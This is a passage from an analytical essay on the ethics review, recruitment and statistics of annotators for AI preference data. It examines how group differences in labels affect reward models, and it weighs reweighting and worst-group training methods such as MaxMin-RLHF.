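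If the developer also records an annotator's ethnicity and compares how different groups choose, there is little doubt that the researchers are analysing information about her to draw general conclusions about people like her. Correcting underrepresentation usually involves such a comparison, which requires knowing who belongs to each group. Annotators on a project that tries to correct underrepresentation therefore have a stronger claim to ethics review than annotators who are never asked who they are.

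Review boards differ on what counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count, because the questions are about menus. Loyola University's guidance covers almost any interaction with participants if the researchers plan to publish the data. The same ranking project could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

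### The case for counting more annotators

Shmueli and colleagues read the rule more broadly. They sorted the crowdsourced tasks in language-processing papers into labelling (34%), evaluation (43%) and production of new text (23%). Ranking answers is evaluation, and they note that such scores may reflect a worker's values or beliefs. Hate-speech labels can likewise give some indication of a worker's politics. They cite University of Washington guidance that asking crowdworkers what they think about something usually yields information about the workers themselves.

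Even a grammar-tagging task can give researchers information about the annotator. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, automatically gives researchers each worker's completion time and permanent ID. At one time, people could find a worker's Amazon product reviews by entering the ID into a search engine. Shmueli and colleagues therefore consider the ID identifiable private information and argue that researchers who obtain it must apply for ethics review, whatever the task. Researchers can avoid this requirement by storing only pseudonyms that nobody can trace back to the workers.

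Shmueli and colleagues call the status of some crowdworkers a "gray area" and warn that counting all of them as human subjects could have a "chilling effect" on universities while companies carried on as before. They want researchers to apply the Belmont principles whether or not the law requires a review. Kaushik and colleagues overstate this position when they describe it as treating all crowdworkers as human subjects.

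For preference data about contested questions, the broader reading seems better. Developers pay people to rank such answers largely because the rankings depend on who makes them, so it would be odd to treat them as no more personal than a list of verbs. When annotators label grammar, their timing data and worker IDs seem a roundabout reason to call them research subjects, though a good reason to protect their privacy.

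Research on human subjects does not always get a full review either. The Common Rule exempts several kinds of low-risk research, and Shmueli and colleagues expect most crowdsourced language tasks to qualify. Researchers aren't supposed to decide for themselves that their work is exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", but only if the researcher has no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing, which rules out a project built on hateful posts. The exemption for surveys and interviews has no such condition. If a board counted rating posts as a survey, and the researchers kept no identifying details, the project might avoid the rules on consent and vulnerable participants. For research subject to Subpart C, which covers prisoners, these exemptions apply only if the study targets a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally.

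### How splitting a project avoids review

Suppose a university team pays 300 refugees to rank chatbot answers and records each person's ethnicity next to a random number. If the team compares the ethnic groups, it needs an ethics review. Kaushik and colleagues describe how researchers could get the same result without a review.

The team trains a model on the rankings, leaves the ethnicity column alone, and releases the whole anonymous dataset. It has arguably analysed only information *from* the refugees. A team at another university then downloads the dataset and compares the groups. The second team has never interacted with the refugees and can't identify them, so it may not need a review either. The refugees did the same work and the research produced the same knowledge, but no board reviewed how the first team recruited or treated them.

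Several teams released question-answering and reasoning datasets with anonymous worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to show that models trained on some workers' examples did poorly on other workers' examples, and they trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues think that none of these studies necessarily needed an ethics review, though a single team doing both the collection and the analysis would have needed one. They don't accuse anyone of splitting the work on purpose. Machine-learning researchers often collect data first and think of questions later, so a project can go unreviewed without anyone intending it.

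The risk is greater when the task is unpleasant. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and also developed a classification of offensive language. Kaushik and colleagues note that someone could use such data to infer how prone individual workers were to using particular kinds of abuse, or how skilled they were at it. A red-teamer who was only following instructions would not want strangers to study this.

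Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the Common Rule, so that it would cover a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" information about people. The first team would then need approval before collecting any data that it planned to publish. A team could still avoid this requirement by keeping the data private and submitting the collection and the analysis as separate studies. To address this, they suggest that boards review a whole portfolio of related studies at once. That would require researchers to predict which questions they will ask, which they often can't do.

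### Why company work is mostly out of reach

If a private developer hires the annotator instead of a university, the Common Rule will often not apply, even if the developer records her ethnicity and analyses it. The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. According to Shmueli and colleagues, virtually all American universities extend it to their other research on people, whoever funds it. A company that funds its own research has no such obligation unless it has agreed to follow the rule or another law applies.

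A developer may also argue that it isn't doing research. The Common Rule counts work as research only if its purpose is to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and training a chatbot on an annotator's ratings is product development. Publishing a paper about the method looks much more like research, but a privately funded project would still fall outside the rule. So OpenAI or Anthropic could collect the same judgments as a university, from the same people and at greater scale, without the review the university would need.

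Whether the Common Rule applies depends more on who funds a study than on where it takes place. It covers federally supported research outside the United States, so a study in the camp funded by an American government grant would have to comply with it or follow foreign procedures that the funding agency accepts as at least equivalent. A vendor working for a private developer in the same camp would not have to do either. Company policies and labour law may still protect the vendor's annotators, but neither requires anything equivalent to an independent board's approval before recruitment begins.

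A company can submit to ethics review voluntarily, but review takes time, and a board might reject a profitable project. If competitors skip review, a conscientious company has a commercial reason to skip it too. This is the usual argument for making review compulsory.

### What published papers disclose

Audits of published papers give some idea of how often AI researchers have sought ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues searched 6,776 papers published at three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 122 discussed payment and only 14, or 2%, mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it.

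Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, used a program to search AI conference papers for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the matches to find studies that had collected new data from crowdworkers. They found 143 such papers from 2018 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and made the same count at ICLR, another AI conference. For comparison, they examined papers mentioning Mechanical Turk in Springer journals and at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

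| Papers using crowdworkers | Number | Ethics review | Pay | Consent | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

AI and psychology papers differ in how often they report ethics review partly because they ask participants to do different things. About 95% of the psychology papers studied participants' own behaviour, while 70% of the NeurIPS papers had people evaluate something. Among NeurIPS papers that studied behaviour, 45% reported a review, against 73% in psychology. Only 22 NeurIPS papers fell into that group, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the type of task doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

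These figures count only what researchers reported. Some teams surely had approval and didn't mention it, and some of the others may not have needed it. The demographic figures are more informative, because readers who don't know who the annotators were can't judge which groups are missing or whether the annotators were in a position to refuse. About nine in ten of the NeurIPS papers leave both questions unanswered.

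Conferences can improve some kinds of disclosure, as a checklist at NeurIPS shows. Introduced in 2021, it asked authors for the estimated hourly wage and for ethics approvals "if applicable". In a year, the share of papers reporting pay rose from 12% to 54%, but the share reporting ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. One likely reason is that every author who hires people has a wage to report, whereas "if applicable" leaves authors to decide whether their annotators are human subjects.

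All of these figures are several years old, and most predate the boom in chatbots. *TEDI* (2025) audited the documentation of more than 100 datasets containing human voices and found that only a few documented consent, privacy and harmful content. Datasets gathered directly from people or through crowdsourcing did so more often than those scraped from the internet. This is indirect evidence about alignment data, because voice recordings raise privacy problems that rankings don't, but it suggests that poor documentation persisted after the older papers.

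### Pay as a substitute for consent

Paying subjects does not exempt research from the Common Rule, and medical researchers have long paid subjects for their time. But pay is easier to report than consent, and researchers often treat it as if it settled the other ethical questions. Shmueli and colleagues describe a general view in the field that paying crowdworkers at least the minimum wage leaves no further ethical concerns. They quote the claim that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" from Carnegie Mellon University teaching material.

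In another example of the same habit, the 2026 paper *MedFabric* treats pay of $50 an hour as proof that nobody was "financially coerced". A wage can't prove this, because a vendor that pays well can still threaten its annotators. Good pay is evidence against exploitation, but only if $50 an hour is a fair rate for the work.

An American doctor could easily turn down $50 an hour, but for the woman in the camp it is 25 times what the kitchen pays. A board following the *Belmont Report* might take that as a sign of undue influence. To find out whether she could refuse, the board would need to know how she gets by without the job and whether the vendor would offer her anything else if she said no.

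## Studies comparing labels from different groups

The vendor wants the woman in the camp as an annotator partly because she can read posts that its other annotators can't. It may also expect her to judge those posts differently from someone who speaks the same language but has never fled a war. Her language skills are easy to check, but it is harder to find out whether her background changes her judgments and whether that change would affect the model.

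People often treat three findings as one: groups give different labels on average, a person's group predicts that person's own labels, and changing the annotators changes the model. Each can be true without the next. Suppose 60% of refugees and 52% of other readers call a post hateful. The averages differ by eight points, but "hateful" is still the best guess for any single reader, so knowing whether that reader is a refugee doesn't improve the guess. If the developer trains on majority verdicts, both groups give the label "hateful" and the resulting model is the same.

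### Average differences between groups

Groups differ on average in how they label, most clearly when they judge hate speech, toxicity and emotional tone. Researchers can see these differences only if several people from each group label the same material. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to collect such labels. It contains conversations between people and a chatbot, many safety ratings of each conversation, and demographic details about every rater. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses to each question. That is enough to compare the spread of answers within each group, which a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" wouldn't show. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to measure group differences in safety ratings, but its design alone doesn't show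 how large they are.

*STAR*, a red-teaming study by Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of targeted recruitment. Red-teamers tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. Annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule against such content. The annotators normally belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers gave some dialogues to outsiders for comparison. For hate speech, members of the attacked group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a statistically significant gap. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

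The nine-point gap for hate speech is safer to rely on than the study's combined result. Members flagged 45% of all the dialogues, but the paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 39% in a table and 30% in the text. Neither figure is consistent with the 41% that outsiders flagged under each rule. Only 17% of the dialogues had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. All the dialogues were in English.

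Members differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. Members objected more often when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's bigoted remark, and more likely to clear the chatbot because it gave a disclaimer or refused. A developer that hired only outsiders would therefore catch some faults and miss others.

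The researchers also had members write half of the attacks on each group and outsiders write the other half, and found no significant difference in how often the two sets worked. This matters for consent because the study gives developers a reason to ask people to recognise abuse of their own group, but no comparable reason to ask them to write it. The result doesn't settle the question, because the researchers had expected members to write attacks closer to those of real abusers, and success rates don't measure that.

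*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany who had no particular connection to the material. Each participant rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, emotional awareness and stereotyping, which produced 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher on the same measure than liberals did.

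Those percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they most likely describe changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. A 44% increase in the odds would turn an even chance into a 59% chance, so the differences are probably smaller than they sound. Ali and colleagues report results for gender, age, politics and ethnicity on each of the five qualities, and only seven of those 20 combinations were statistically significant. Ethnicity made no detectable difference to toxicity ratings, and helpfulness ratings varied only with age.

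For the PRISM dataset by Kirk and colleagues, participants held 8,011 live conversations on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a sliding scale. Each participant also filled in a survey, which let the researchers rank the models separately for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

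Some of that movement in the model rankings is probably noise, since the rankings also shifted when the researchers drew 100 participants at random. Some of it may reflect what people asked instead of what they liked. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. About 11% of the links that Kirk and colleagues tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. A model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, so a group that discussed controversial subjects more would have ranked it higher. The researchers reduced this problem by using only participants who had held the same mix of conversation types. They also found that people who asked the same thing still disagreed, including seven religious and seven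 irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists.

Other tasks show hardly any group difference. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten annotators read each of a large set of short scenarios and choose the preferable of two actions. Across about 23,000 judgments, all recorded demographic groups chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Averaging over many scenarios could hide group differences that run in opposite directions on particular scenarios. Even so, the result counts against assuming that any subjective question will divide people by age, gender or ethnicity.

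Differences within a group can also be much larger than differences between groups. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, participants chose among answers that the researchers had picked to express different values. One answer might favour tradition and religion, another secular reasoning, and a third a balance of the two. In all five countries, substantial numbers preferred each kind. A developer that added a hundred Indians to an American team would get a wide range of views, and it would be wrong to treat any one of them as the Indian view.

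### Predicting one person's label

A person's demographic profile is a poor guide to how they will label a particular text. The best evidence comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels in total from 2,614 American annotators. The annotators rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations, and whether other tweets were positive or negative. The safety ratings came from a smaller part of DICES, a dataset built to capture differences between groups.

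The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each annotator's label, and varied the information it received about that annotator. One version received only the text. A second also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an ID number, which let it learn the annotator's habits from their other labels. A fourth received the text, the demographic details and the ID number.

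Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions of how annotators in its training data would label new texts. Annotators' ID numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. The researchers then tested the model on annotators who were not in the training data, where an ID number is useless because the model has no earlier labels to link it to. Demographics added almost nothing to what the model could predict from the text alone, though they should have helped if, say, older women tend to find certain comments ruder.

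To explain why demographics had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues separated people with rare profiles from people with common ones. Suppose only one annotator in the data is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree. His profile identifies him just as an ID number would, so the model can use it to learn his personal habits. Nearly all the improvement came from annotators with rare profiles. For annotators who shared a profile with many others, the gains were small and inconsistent, which suggests the model had learned very little about groups.

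This is strong evidence about how Americans judge the tone of ordinary text, but it doesn't cover everyone a developer might recruit. The four census-style categories don't record whether someone has lived in a refugee camp, and the study couldn't compare countries. Most of the texts also had no special connection to the annotator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest identity effects when there was such a connection, as when LGBTQ people rated homophobic comments. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did.

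Nobody could predict individual preferences perfectly, because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person chose between the two answers with the same odds on both days, even a perfect model of that person would be right at most about 80% of the time. Someone who picks their favourite four times in five will match their earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The sample was tiny, and the task, judging how well a chatbot used stored information about its user, may be unusually hard to answer consistently. But some of the apparent disagreement between annotators must come from individuals' own inconsistency.

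Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, suggest another reason why demographics predict so little: people may not draw on relevant experience they have when they label. Their 104 annotators, all living in the United States or Canada, each rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm. According to their profiles on the recruitment platform, half had direct experience of the topic, such as being a migrant in the case of immigration.

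Sixty of the annotators also had a short guided conversation with an AI model before they started. They read a neutral description of a dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants, and answered up to five questions from the model about how the dispute connected with their own lives. The model then turned their answers into a first-person story, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without this conversation.

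People chosen for their experience rated the posts as more relevant to them, averaging 3.38 on a five-point scale against 2.97 for the others, but their harm ratings were not detectably different (p = .61). The conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale (p = .029). The increase was 0.28 points among people with direct experience and 0.40 among people without it. The evidence for these group increases is weaker than it looks, because the tests treated each person's ten labels as if they came from ten different people.

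The finding about screening is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Dividing people by topic, experience and conversation left some groups with only six annotators, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking direct experience reported having it, which would have made any difference harder to detect. The screening also put members of several minority religions into one category, so a Buddhist may have rated a post about Muslims. *STAR* matched annotators to the specific group under attack and collected thousands of dialogues, which may be why it found a difference and this study didn't.

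The benefit of the conversation may also not extend far beyond the study. Munir and colleagues used artificial posts, chosen to look innocent to most readers but not to people with first-hand knowledge of the subject. They therefore call their effects an "upper bound" on what the method would achieve with ordinary posts. Annotators who have just discussed prejudice may also guess that the researchers want them to find it. The researchers reply that people who had the conversation agreed with each other *less* than the others did, whereas trying to please the researchers should have made them agree more. This is some evidence against the concern, but agreement could also have fallen if only some people had tried to please.

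A closer reading of 24 annotators' written explanations is more suggestive. Among those recruited as lacking direct experience, the share of explanations that drew on the writer's own life rose from 10% without the conversation to 48% with it. They often drew on parts of their lives that the screening hadn't asked about. Some people rating posts about gender, for instance, wrote about class or where they had grown up. A developer may therefore already employ people with useful knowledge that nobody has asked them about. But a conversation can't supply a language or an experience that nobody on the team has, and annotators are asked for more than a label. Several participants disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status, which would be riskier for the woman in the camp to tell a vendor's chatbot.

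### From different labels to a different model

Researchers have the least evidence on whether new annotators would change a deployed chatbot. They have shown that training on different groups' ratings can change small open models, but they have not had the same access to the commercial systems that most people use.

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They trained separate copies of seven open models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each side. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. The effects were consistent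 across the seven models. Changing who rated toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and changing who rated emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

The models trained on White participants' ratings may have scored higher without being better. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so their ratings may have left the training less to correct. The scores also came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time but may be biased. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that 23 open models asked to judge texts came closest to the ratings of White, college-educated annotators. GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of them, but if it leans the same way, it would tend to give higher scores to the models trained on White participants' ratings. The evidence that the models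 differ is therefore stronger than the evidence about which one users would prefer.

In the same experiments, how the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training. Averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 22.9 points, and using the majority's verdict reduced it by 15.8. Using only answers on which everyone agreed reduced it by just 3.9 points, probably partly because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data. The amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, since averaging left one label per answer, as majority voting normally does, and still worked much better. The gap of more than 8 points between keeping every rating and taking the majority's verdict is over twice the gap between women's ratings and men's. A developer who recruits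 refugees carefully could therefore still lose much of what they contribute by training only on majority verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement can be hidden even before labeling begins, because annotators can only choose among the answers they see, and most models write similar ones. Suppose a user says she is struggling with a loss. Some annotators would want a reply that draws on her faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, both groups have to pick one of those, and the developer never learns that they disagree. The researchers tested 21 leading models on everyday requests. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers did not include one that expressed traditional values, or one that put economic and physical security first.

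To see how this affects training, the researchers replaced the annotators with an AI judge that always favoured one set of values. Even with this judge, training on choices among ordinary candidate answers, including those in PRISM, made the models express the favoured values barely more often than before. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". Models trained on choices among those answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. More varied annotators can therefore make little difference until the developer also gives them more varied answers to choose from.

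Meta, where most of the team worked, used this method to collect a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The project shows that a large company can gather broad preference data without very low pay, at least in widely spoken languages and through an established labelling platform. The training experiments relied on the AI judge, so they don't show that these annotators' preferences would change a model.

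Researchers have also audited finished reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) checked how often nine such models preferred the same answers as the participants in PRISM. The gap between the group a model agreed with most and the group it agreed with least ranged across the models from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

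Comparing only the extremes exaggerates the differences, especially where some groups are small. One model's gap of 10.1 points for religion wasn't statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from an uneven supply of annotators around the world, but they didn't test this. In their most relevant comparison, two reward models built on the same underlying model but trained on different preference data had gaps for religion of 14.9 and 9.9 points. The preference data therefore seem to affect the gap, but the two datasets may differ in their questions and candidate answers as well as in who labelled them.

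Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American opinion polls, using the score that each model gave to every possible answer. The overall match with people's opinions depended mainly on the model. But the order of the 60 demographic groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order was very consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues found the closest match with college graduates. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but together they make it hard to name one group that AI models always favour. Elle gathered most of the data in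 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

The choice of annotators can affect which model people get, even without any retraining. Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel choosing one of the 21 models for everybody. When the panel was 100 White Americans, the outcome was worse for non-White Americans than when it was a representative 100, but slightly better for the population as a whole, so a population average would have hidden the harm to the minority. The most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models, so no panel could have found one that most people preferred.

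A developer can also remove differences between annotators before training begins, as OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT probably did. Coyne describes an earlier project in which the researchers gave annotators about 100 of their own comparisons to show what they wanted. If a vendor hired the woman in the camp on those terms, any answer that reflected her own experience rather than what the researchers wanted would count as a mistake, and she could lose the job if she made enough of them.

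## How many people a correction needs, and what can replace them

A developer that does want the woman's own judgment may still not need many people like her. The more effective the substitutes for recruitment are, the fewer people a vendor has to approach whose other options are poor.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer wants to know what share of a group finds a particular chatbot answer offensive, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of people needed is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*², where *p* is the true share and *e* is the margin of error. The developer doesn't know *p* in advance, so they assume the worst case of 0.5 and get 96.04, which rounds up to 97 people.

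The number of members needed, 97, barely depends on the group's size, but finding them by random sampling takes more recruits when the group is smaller. If the group is 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 9,700 people to contain 97 members on average, and about 11,400 to have a 95% chance of containing at least 97. A developer that recruits by group membership needs to recruit only 97 people.

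Suppose the vendor has a panel of 100,000 people with the same makeup as the population. Only 1,000 of them belong to the group, so the vendor invites 97 of them, or nearly one in ten. To measure a group of 60,000 equally well, it also invites 97 people, or about one in 620. Each member of the small group is therefore about 60 times as likely to be invited. This follows from wanting equally good information about groups of unequal size, even if nobody treats the small group unfairly.

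If 97 targeted recruits each work five hours, paying them $24 an hour instead of $12 adds 97 × 5 × $12 = $5,820. Five hours' work from 9,700 random recruits would cost $582,000 even at the lower rate, though it would also provide data on everyone else. A developer that saves this much by targeting should be able to afford to double the pay.

Five hours each is a light burden, but a sample of 97 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that to 5 points takes 385 people, more than a third of the group's members on the panel. Comparing two groups of 97 gives a margin of about 14 points on the difference, too wide to detect the nine-point gap in hate-speech ratings that *STAR* found. These margins also apply to only one answer at a time. To measure the group's view of 10,000 answers separately, the developer would need 970,000 judgments. At two minutes each, that is about 32 hours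 of work for each of the 1,000 members, compared with about half an hour each for the group of 60,000. In practice, developers collect far fewer labels per answer and rely on the reward model to generalize from them.

### People in two groups, and people who refuse

Some people belong to two small groups. If the groups are unrelated and each makes up 1% of the panel, 10 of the 100,000 people belong to both. Separate projects for the two groups would each invite 9.7% of their group, so someone in both has about an 18% chance of being invited at least once. A recruiter may also prefer to ask these ten first, since each fills a place in both samples.

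Ten people are too few to show what people in both groups think. The panel would need 970,000 members to include 97 such people, and the vendor would have to ask all 97. Small groups often overlap more than this, and refugees and speakers of the woman's language probably do. If 200 panel members belonged to both groups, the vendor would still have to ask nearly half of them to reach 97.

The formula also assumes that people who accept the job resemble people who refuse it. Suppose half of the group's 1,000 members find a post hateful. If reading such posts upsets them, perhaps only 30% of them would take the job, compared with 60% of the others. The willing annotators would be 150 people who find the post hateful and 300 who don't. A sample of them would put the share who find it hateful at about 33% instead of 50%, and recruiting more of them wouldn't fix the error.

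A developer has a statistical reason to want fewer refusals, which is dangerous if the vendor achieves this by penalizing people who refuse. Better pay or shorter sessions could also bring in reluctant people, without threatening anyone.

### Giving extra weight to the people already there

Reweighting is the cheapest alternative to recruitment. The developer weights each annotator's labels by *w* = *P*/*S*, where *P* is their group's share of the population and *S* is its share of the annotators. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this to simulated annotators of two types, A and B. Each type is half the population, but type A supplies two-thirds of the annotators, so the weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Because B's weight is twice A's, the method adds a second copy of every B label. Type A was less inclined to call a text hate speech,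 so the unadjusted data contained too few hate speech labels.

Copying a person's label doesn't add another person's opinion. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate. The loss is small in the example with types A and B, where 300 people count as about 267. But if a group makes up 10% of the population and only 2 of a developer's 1,000 annotators belong to it, each of the two gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 172. If both happen to be unusually strict, the weighted data will make a tenth of the population look strict.

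Reweighting can correct for a group that is somewhat underrepresented but not for one that is nearly absent, which is when the developer would most like to avoid recruiting. It also assumes that the few members already in the data resemble those who are missing. A refugee with a laptop and a university degree, for example, may not share the views of people in the camp.

Even perfect weights would give a group that makes up 1% of the population only 1% of the influence, so a developer could measure the group's views well and still barely train on them.

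### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) address this problem by changing what the chatbot learns to maximise. They first prove a limit on ordinary training, in which one reward model averages everybody's preferences. The resulting chatbot must fall short of the best one for a particular group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the data. Doubling a group's share from 1% to 2% lowers 1 − η only from 0.99 to 0.98, so recruiting a few more members barely reduces the minimum shortfall.

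Their method fits several reward models instead of one. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group that the chatbot serves worst, according to that group's reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to serve that group better. Because the method sorts annotators by their choices, nobody has to declare their ethnicity or refugee status. But the groups it finds may not match any that the developer was worried about.

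Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Judged by the second group's preferences, answers from MaxMin training beat the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary training at ten to one.

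That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin on an even mix of annotators. Ordinary training on an even mix scored 52%, so the new objective probably contributed about 8 of the 15 points. On two other pairs of preferences, the objective added only 2 or 3 points for the second side.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) then tested what happens when the worst-off group also supplies little of the data. When it repeated one of the original experiments, on film reviews, MaxMin came close to parity between the minority and the majority only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. MaxMin learns each group's reward model from that group's labels alone, so how well it can serve a small group depends on how well it can predict that group's preferences from few labels.

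A 20% requirement would be hard to meet for a group that is 1% of the population. A project with 5,000 annotators would need 1,000 from the group, which is every member on the illustrative panel. But the 20% figure comes from one small task. According to the paper's analysis, the error depends on how many labels the group supplies, not on its share, so a smaller share might be enough in a much larger dataset.

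### Borrowing what groups have in common

Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's data to learn what groups share. Their reward model reduces each answer to a few features learned from the whole dataset, then weights those features separately for each group. If both groups care about brevity, for instance, the model can learn to recognise a brief answer from the majority's many labels, and it needs the minority's few labels only to estimate how much the minority cares about brevity. The training still aims to satisfy the worst-off group.

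They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For reviews, the majority wanted conciseness, while the minority cared mostly about positivity and somewhat about conciseness. For mathematics, the majority mainly wanted short solutions, while the minority mainly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction with the answers. A model given the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

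| Minority share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority supplies little of the data. On mathematics, MaxMin did better than feature sharing once the minority's share reached 15%, presumably because MaxMin then had enough labels to learn that group's preferences separately. The gain from sharing was also small in a dialogue experiment in the extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025). At a 1% share, the minority's win rate was 34% with shared features and 33% with MaxMin.

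Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the preferences in the review and mathematics experiments from formulas instead of collecting them from people, and gave both groups in each task a trait in common. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it guarantees the shared trait that the algorithm needs to work. If a new insult has spread only in the camp, the majority's labels contain no information about it, and the developer would still have to ask somebody who knows the word.

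A developer who aims to please the worst-off group also has to identify it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If the developer adds ten points to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices, but that group may no longer be the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and restrict the form of the reward models so that scores become comparable. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't show that the chatbot serves the lowest-scoring group worst.

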